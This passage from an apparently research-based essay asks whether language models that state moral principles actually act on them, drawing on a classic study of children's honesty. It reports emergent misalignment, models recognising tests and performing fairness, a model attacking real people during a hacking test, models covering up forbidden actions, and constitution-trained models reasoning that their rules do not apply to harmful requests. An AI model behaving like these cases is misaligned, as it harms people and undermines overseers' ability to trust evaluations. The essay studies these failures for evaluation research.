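The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents alone. If such documents work mainly by changing what a model learns from later examples of good conduct, as Li and colleagues found, they would have less effect on OpenAI's models, which were given no such examples. Anthropic's documents also explained the principles of one particular assistant, while OpenAI's were stories about various AIs. On the blackmail test, which was closest to Anthropic's test, OpenAI's model behaved better after training on stories of good AIs than after training on stories of bad ones.

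### How far good and bad training spread

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher, Jack Lindsey, gave a more pessimistic summary in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other systems had aimed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is compatible with the results on advice, since a method can be good without solving the problem, but it suggests that the advice experiment was a favorable case.

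There is some evidence on the other side. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents invented training methods against ten kinds of misconduct, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in long conversations designed to expose misconduct, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, each agent worked on one kind of misconduct at a time. The results show that training against deception can carry over from one test of deception to another, but two such tests are more alike than deception and flattery are.

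Training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can also make it behave badly on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws for users who had not asked for them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Weckauff and colleagues found similar effects with bad medical or financial advice, so the problem is not limited to code.

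Experiments on emergent misalignment are better evidence of a general trait than anything in the Inquiry. Two kinds of misconduct may be correlated because the same company trained against both. But in these experiments, the researchers changed one kind of conduct and others changed with it, so the different kinds must share a cause inside the model.

If models have such a trait, it is puzzling that training in good conduct so often fails to carry over to other situations. One explanation is that some examples reveal more about character than others. Slipping security flaws into a stranger's program suggests malice, and a malicious character would do harm elsewhere too. Declining to blackmail Kyle suggests very little, because almost any character would decline, including a selfish one that expects to be caught. Doris similarly said that we learn little about a person from behavior that nearly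 everyone shares.

A result from Betley and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but in these examples the users had requested it for a computer security class. That copy did not become hostile, although only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed. In Anthropic's experiment, examples of good conduct also had much more effect when they included the reasons for it.

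Part of the asymmetry may also come from measurement. An ordinary model almost never gives hostile answers, so even a small increase is easy to see. Training in good conduct can hardly show any benefit on most questions, because the model already behaves well on them. The training's effects show up only in situations where the model would otherwise behave badly, and those are harder to find.

The model trained on flawed code answered normally about four times out of five, even on questions selected to reveal the problem. As with the children, the model seems to have a real general tendency, but it predicts any single act poorly.

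### Models that recognize a test

All these experiments depend on the model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. Hartshorne and May required their tests to have low visibility because children who suspect a test will be on their best behavior, and models now suspect tests very often. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

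Claude's constitution asks the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, so a model could suspect a test every time and still follow the principle. Anthropic tried to measure how such suspicion affects the model's choices by examining its internal activity during audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can tell how much to discount the good results.

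Training a model on written principles can make its behavior worse. During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real, uninvolved people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in reconstructions that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. They also found that it often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people.

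One way around the problem is to make the moral question harder to notice. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, did this for fairness. They suspected that models treat a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman" as a sign of a test for prejudice. They presented each of 100 everyday dilemmas in three ways. The neutral version didn't mention anyone's sex, race or religion. The direct version gave a label for each of four people, A to D. In the puzzle version, the model had to work out the same facts from clues such as "A and C have the same race" and "If C is a man then A is Hispanic." The model then said what should happen if A, for example, was the person in the dilemma.

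Three human raters had marked which option was better for that person. Suppose the dilemma is whether to report an employee who took supplies home. If a model's answer is not to report in the neutral version, but to report when the employee is a Hispanic woman, that counts as a decision turned against her. A change in the other direction counts as a decision turned in her favor. A perfectly fair model would make neither change, at least in dilemmas where identity is irrelevant.

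Averaged over models and groups, decisions turned against the person 4.4 percentage points more often in the puzzle version than in the direct one, while decisions in the person's favor rose by only 0.9 points. Every model in the main results worked out both sex and group correctly at least 91 percent of the time, and the shift remained when Shafiei and colleagues counted only correct solutions, so failed puzzles alone don't explain it.

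The 13 models in the main results differed widely, which the averages don't show. With Ministral 8B, the share of decisions that turned against women rose from 13.2 to 22.7 percent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 10.4 to 9.0 percent. Three models, including GPT-4o, moved in the person's favor overall when they had to solve the puzzle. A developer could therefore pick a different model as the fairest depending on which version of the test it used.

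Shafiei and colleagues call this pattern performative compliance, meaning that a model is fair when the question looks like a test of fairness. Their data also fit other descriptions. With direct labels, the models on average favored women by 2.8 points and Asian people by 3.9, so some of what disappeared in the puzzle version was favoritism rather than equal treatment.

The puzzles also did more than change how visible the label was. Solving a logic problem first might make a model stricter with everyone, regardless of identity. The researchers argue that a general disturbance would have changed decisions equally in both directions, but greater strictness would not. Pairing a dilemma with an equally hard puzzle about something irrelevant, such as the colors of four hats, would have separated the two explanations, but none of the three versions did this.

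A puzzle about race and sex also doesn't look much like ordinary work. It contains the words "Hispanic" and "woman," and a model could easily recognize it as a test. Earlier researchers used more natural cues, such as dialects and names, and found that models suppress prejudice when they see a label but show it when the cue is indirect. But a name is an uncertain clue to someone's identity, so a model that treats two names differently may have drawn different conclusions about who the people are. The puzzles remove that uncertainty, but they look artificial.

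## What a correct statement of principle is evidence of

Children who lie can usually explain that lying is wrong, and so can children who confess. The explanation is evidence of honesty only if honest children give it more often than dishonest ones do. Likewise, how much weight a language model's statement of a principle deserves depends on how much more often models that follow the principle state it than models that don't.

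### Measuring the weight of an answer

A principle regulates someone's conduct if the conduct would change when the principle changed. To measure how strongly an answer points to regulated conduct, one can use the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of regulated agents who give the answer / share of unregulated agents who give it

The odds after hearing the answer equal the odds before hearing it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

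The Inquiry's data allow a rough calculation. In a written test called Provocations, children read short stories and marked what someone did as right, excusable or wrong. In one story, John cheats on a test to help his class win a contest for high grades. In another, Helen cheats because nearly everyone else in her class is cheating. Hartshorne and May published how children who had cheated themselves and children who had not answered, but they did not calculate likelihood ratios. The ratios below are a new calculation from their counts, using children who never cheated as a stand-in for regulated ones:

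| Answer | Never cheated | Cheated | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| John was wrong | 83 of 99 | 216 of 259 | 1.0 |
| John was right | 1 of 99 | 13 of 259 | 0.2 |
| Helen was wrong | 87 of 100 | 235 of 258 | 0.96 |
| Helen was right | 5 of 100 | 5 of 258 | 2.6 |

Honest children were no more likely than cheaters to say that John was wrong to cheat. The margin of error for the ratio between the two groups' rates runs from about 0.9 to 1.1. Of all the children, 28 percent never cheated, and the percentage was the same among those who condemned John.

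Some of the honest children may have had no need to cheat, so they are an imperfect stand-in for children regulated by a rule against cheating. But this can't have lowered the ratio much. Even if the rule regulated all 83 honest children who condemned John, and nobody else, the ratio would be only about 1.3, because so many cheaters condemned him too.

Cheaters were about five times as likely as honest children to call John right, and Hartshorne and May called this one of the most conspicuous differences they found. But the difference may be due to chance, because only one honest child gave this answer. If a second had, the ratio would have been about 2.5. If the groups did not really differ, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 6 percent of the time. The responses to Helen's story are also evidence against a real difference, since half of the ten children who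 approved of her cheating had never cheated.

Hartshorne and May also tested whether unusual answers could indicate dishonesty when combined. They made a scoring key from the answers that best separated 25 very dishonest children from 25 honest ones, then tried it on the most honest and most dishonest children in a new group of 500. The two new groups' scores on the key differed by 2.7 standard errors, just short of the three they required, while their cheating scores differed by twelve standard errors.

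### Why a model's recitation carries little weight

Language models have had far more training in stating principles than these children had. That makes their statements weaker evidence, by the following argument:

1. A correct statement is evidence that a principle regulates conduct only to the extent that regulated models make it more often than unregulated ones.
2. Training on text about a principle, and on good answers to questions about it, makes almost every assistant state it correctly.
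3. The training has this effect whether or not the principle regulates what the assistant does.
4. Therefore regulated and unregulated assistants state the principle about equally often.
5. Therefore a correct statement is very weak evidence that the principle regulates conduct.

If 99.9 percent of regulated models and 99 percent of unregulated ones can say why falsifying a medical record is wrong, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.009 in favor of the model being regulated. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that a model was regulated should raise that to 50.2 percent after hearing it answer correctly.

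It is safe to say that almost every assistant gives the right answer about familiar principles, but less safe for a company's new refund policy. It is more doubtful that training produces the right words regardless of how the model behaves. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, give an example of how words and conduct can diverge. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, on a constitution of five rules, including to be honest and to avoid harm, and then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems.

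Halfway through this second stage, models trained on the constitution gave harmful answers to 60 percent of new requests of this kind, compared with 82 percent for the original model after the same rewards. By the end, the two were about equally harmful. The models trained on the constitution still remembered their rules, but 92 percent of their harmful answers included reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model. One model, asked how to use stolen credit card details without getting caught, cited its rule against serious harm by number and concluded that the request complied with it.

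An examiner who asked this model for its rule about harm would probably have gotten a correct answer. The experiment shows that a model can still state a rule after training has changed how it behaves. It does not show how often released models behave this way, because it used one small model and deliberately rewarded misconduct.

### When a statement tells us more

Questions about principles are still useful, because a model that cannot state a rule is less likely to be following it. A wrong answer can therefore be informative even when a right one is not. In the medical record example, 1 percent of unregulated models fail to explain the rule, compared with 0.1 percent of regulated ones. A developer can reasonably use such questions to find models that need more work, without treating a pass as proof of good conduct.

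But a model can answer wrongly for reasons other than not knowing the rule. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)." An examiner should repeat a question in several forms before concluding that a model doesn't know the rule. It is also possible to act well without being able to explain why, as the 3-year-olds who confessed in Talwar's first experiment suggest.

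A principle may also matter more when a model states it while deciding what to do. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, reasoning about what was at stake moved models' choices toward the rule. But the models that Khursheed and colleagues trained used their reasoning to explain the rule away. Showing them the constitution again, or starting their reasoning with a reminder of it, did not bring the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level. A rule in a model's reasoning may guide the choice or excuse it, so the rest of the reasoning matters more than whether the rule appears.

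Stating a principle correctly is sometimes itself good conduct. If a nurse asks an assistant whether she may alter a patient's record, and it tells her not to and explains why, it has done what she needed. People do rely on such advice, and Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told UAB Reporter (2026) that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's. For an assistant that only gives advice, good answers to realistic questions are direct evidence of good conduct, but they are much weaker evidence of what the same model would do if it had access to the records and a target to meet.

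Finally, a model's statements of principle and its conduct may improve together because developers train both. In Anthropic's experiment, the documents about Claude's constitution improved both recall and behavior. Hartshorne and May found that classes with more moral knowledge often behaved better, even where individual pupils' knowledge predicted little. A shared cause is enough to make statements useful to someone choosing between models, as long as some models state the principles worse than others.

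But later training can break the connection. Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks while still rewarding them for following the constitution in conversation. The conversation training did not reduce cheating on new programming tasks. On simple written tasks, though, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful," the models trained on the constitution exploited the scoring about half as often as the original model.

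### Four abilities behind one word

People who disagree about whether a model "knows" right from wrong may be talking about different abilities. Consider an agent with a rule that it must ask before permanently deleting a user's files:

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Stating the rule | The agent says that it must ask before deleting a file permanently |
| Applying the rule to a new case | It recognizes that emptying the trash counts as permanent deletion |
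| Predicting its own conduct | It says correctly whether it would ask before emptying the trash |
| Acting on the rule | It asks before emptying the trash |

An agent could state the rule, see that it applies to emptying the trash, correctly predict that it would not ask, and then empty the trash without asking. As a group, the youngest children in the sticker study came close to this pattern.

The Inquiry's Recognitions test measured whether children could apply rules to particular acts. It asked them whether acts such as using an out-of-date streetcar transfer were cheating, lying, stealing, some other wrong or not wrong at all. Among 458 pupils, the scores had a correlation of only .03 with cheating on the speed tests, so children who were better at classifying the acts cheated about as much as the others.

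The Inquiry had less success when it asked children to predict their own conduct. A test called Comprehensions asked what they would do in situations such as seeing a classmate cheat, and then what the best thing to do would be. The children almost always gave the same answer to both, so Hartshorne and May dropped the second question. The scores correlated only −.18 with the misuse of answer sheets, no stronger than the −.25 for the Duties test. Many of the children were probably restating the rule as a prediction, and language models that say they would report a crime may be doing this too.

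One advantage of predictions over statements of principle is that conduct can prove them wrong. If a model predicts that it will ask before emptying the trash in nine cases out of ten, a researcher can run a thousand such cases and count how often it asks. Accurate predictions would give the model's developer useful warnings, even if some were about the model's own misconduct.

### Aristotle's drunk man and Dewey's inert ideas

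Philosophers noticed the difference between having the right words and acting on them long before anyone measured it. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks how someone can know that an act is bad and do it anyway, which Socrates had said was impossible. Aristotle answers that people can have knowledge without using it, as when they are asleep, mad or drunk. A drunk man can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles, but this does not show that he has their meaning in mind. Aristotle compares people who give in to temptation to this man, to beginners who can string together the phrases of a science, and to actors on a stage.

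These speakers may all recite the same sentence, but they need different remedies, so the sentence does not show which one to try. The drunk man has to sober up, while the beginner needs time for the knowledge to become part of him. The actor may never have believed his lines. A model that chooses badly when it must answer immediately, but well after reasoning, is somewhat like the drunk man. One that has learned a constitution only as a text is more like the beginner.

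The American philosopher John Dewey (1909), in *Moral Principles in Education*, distinguished "moral ideas," which are ideas of any kind that affect conduct and improve it, from "ideas about morality," which may have no more effect on a person than facts about Egyptian archaeology. In *Theories of Morals*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), Dewey added that lessons learned only for reciting do affect one kind of conduct, "reproducing statements at the demand of others." He also noted that a safecracker and a chemist may describe dynamite in the same words, although their knowledge serves different aims.

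Dewey was too optimistic in thinking that knowledge would govern conduct if people gained it through experience, the way everyone knows not to sit on a hot stove. Many people who know from experience what a hangover feels like drink too much again. But his distinction does not depend on this theory of learning. Whether something is a moral idea in his sense depends on its effect on conduct, so judging this requires knowing how the person would have behaved without the idea.

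### What researchers can do with models but not with children

Researchers can control a model's training, rewrite its instructions, and start it from the same point thousands of times. Hartshorne and May could not repeat a temptation that often with the same boy, because he would have grown bored or suspicious. Researchers can therefore study regulated conduct much more directly in models than in children.

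Models also create a problem that the Inquiry hardly had, because a developer can train a model on the test itself or on close copies of it. Even without such training, a model's training data includes most of the published moral dilemmas, along with what philosophers and psychologists wrote about them. A thoughtful answer about Heinz and the drug probably shows that a child has thought about the dilemma, but a model may be repeating someone else's answer.

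Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to address this. In *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguished moral performance, giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, giving them because of the considerations that matter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of their main concerns as the "facsimile problem," the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing patterns from its training data.

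According to UAB Reporter, Haas and her colleagues, including May, recommend writing questions that models have not seen and varying the details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, so a competent model should change its answer when the question adds the party. Whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday should not affect the answer.

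Many existing tests do not check this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticize evaluations for focusing mainly on whether models agree with human judgments. Some tests have more basic faults. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) examined ETHICS, a widely used collection of moral questions, and found that a model could answer 18 of 100 sampled questions meant to test moral rules just by knowing what is physically impossible.

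One alternative is to grade a model's reasoning as well as its verdict, as *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does. This gives more information, but a model can write about its rules at length and then break them. If another model does the grading, someone also has to establish that the grader is morally competent. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this difficulty by checking whether a model keeps identifying the same moral considerations when only irrelevant details change.

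Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, applied a similar idea to acts. In one of their three scenarios, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions say to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a harmful spill. They worded the same facts in five ways, set five levels of possible harm, and ran each combination 100 times. In further runs they settled the dilemma, for example by having a manager permit the agent to act. They ran each of the nine models 10,500 times across the three scenarios.

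Rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, it changed the rate by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. Some models did respond sensibly to relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an upgrade to a confused elderly customer in 96 percent of runs when it cost almost nothing, but in only 2 percent when it cost half her monthly pension. The 99-point change came from the same model, so a model that responds to relevant facts can also be swayed by wording.

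Libert and colleagues suggest that no one can meaningfully align current agents with human values. Three scenarios are too few to support such a broad conclusion, and the rewordings may have changed how urgent a situation sounded without changing the facts. Models also score higher for choosing consistently, even when reasonable people could choose either way. A model that always obeyed its instructions unless someone with authority said otherwise would score very well, whatever harm the instructions caused.

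### Changing the rule

Most of these proposals change the facts of a case or the wording. Changing the rule while keeping the case the same tests more directly whether the rule regulates conduct. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) calls this the decisive control, but reports only an experiment in which one relevant fact changed. A model can respond correctly to a changed fact because it has learned a pattern that happens to fit the rule. The paper therefore recommends changing only the stated rule, so that the correct answer changes, and adding comparison cases with the rule deleted or shuffled.

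Imagine two agents cleaning up a folder that contains a 45-day-old file. Both can recite whatever rule is in their instructions. The table shows how often each deletes the file without asking:

| Rule in the instructions | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before deleting files less than 60 days old | 2% | 2% |
| Ask only before deleting files less than 30 days old | 97% | 2% |
| No rule about deleting files | 40% | 2% |
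| A rule about something else | 41% | 2% |

Under the 60-day rule, the agents look equally obedient. Only the other rows show that the rule guides Agent A's behavior, while Agent B habitually asks about everything. Good conduct is therefore not enough to show that a rule caused it, just as a well-prepared pupil's honesty does not show that he disapproves of cheating.

Agent B's habit may be safe for deleting files. But its developer would be wrong to expect rewriting the instructions to change what it does, and this could matter a great deal if the habit were harmful. The test measures whether a rule controls the agent's behavior, and people still have to decide whether the rule is good.

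Changing written instructions also cannot test every principle. If an agent starts lying to customers as soon as its instructions permit it, the instructions regulate its conduct, but its developer might have hoped that training had made it honest regardless of its instructions. An honest employee would not start lying because the company handbook changed. It is best to vary instructions on details where either version would be acceptable, such as a period of 30 or 60 days.

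Researchers have to change a model's training to find out whether a principle from that training regulates its conduct. Li and colleagues did this by varying the reasons given for a rule. As Anthropic describes the experiment, examples taught two models to prefer certain cheeses. One model's training documents gave affordability as the reason, and the other's gave favoring America. Each model then extended the preference to other matters in line with its own documents.

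Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI found little difference in realistic tests between models trained on opposite kinds of stories about AI. Khursheed and colleagues trained one model on a version of their constitution without the rule against harm. When harmful answers were rewarded, its conduct changed about as slowly as that of models trained with the rule. The constitution training as a whole had slowed this change, but apparently not because of the rule that seemed most relevant.
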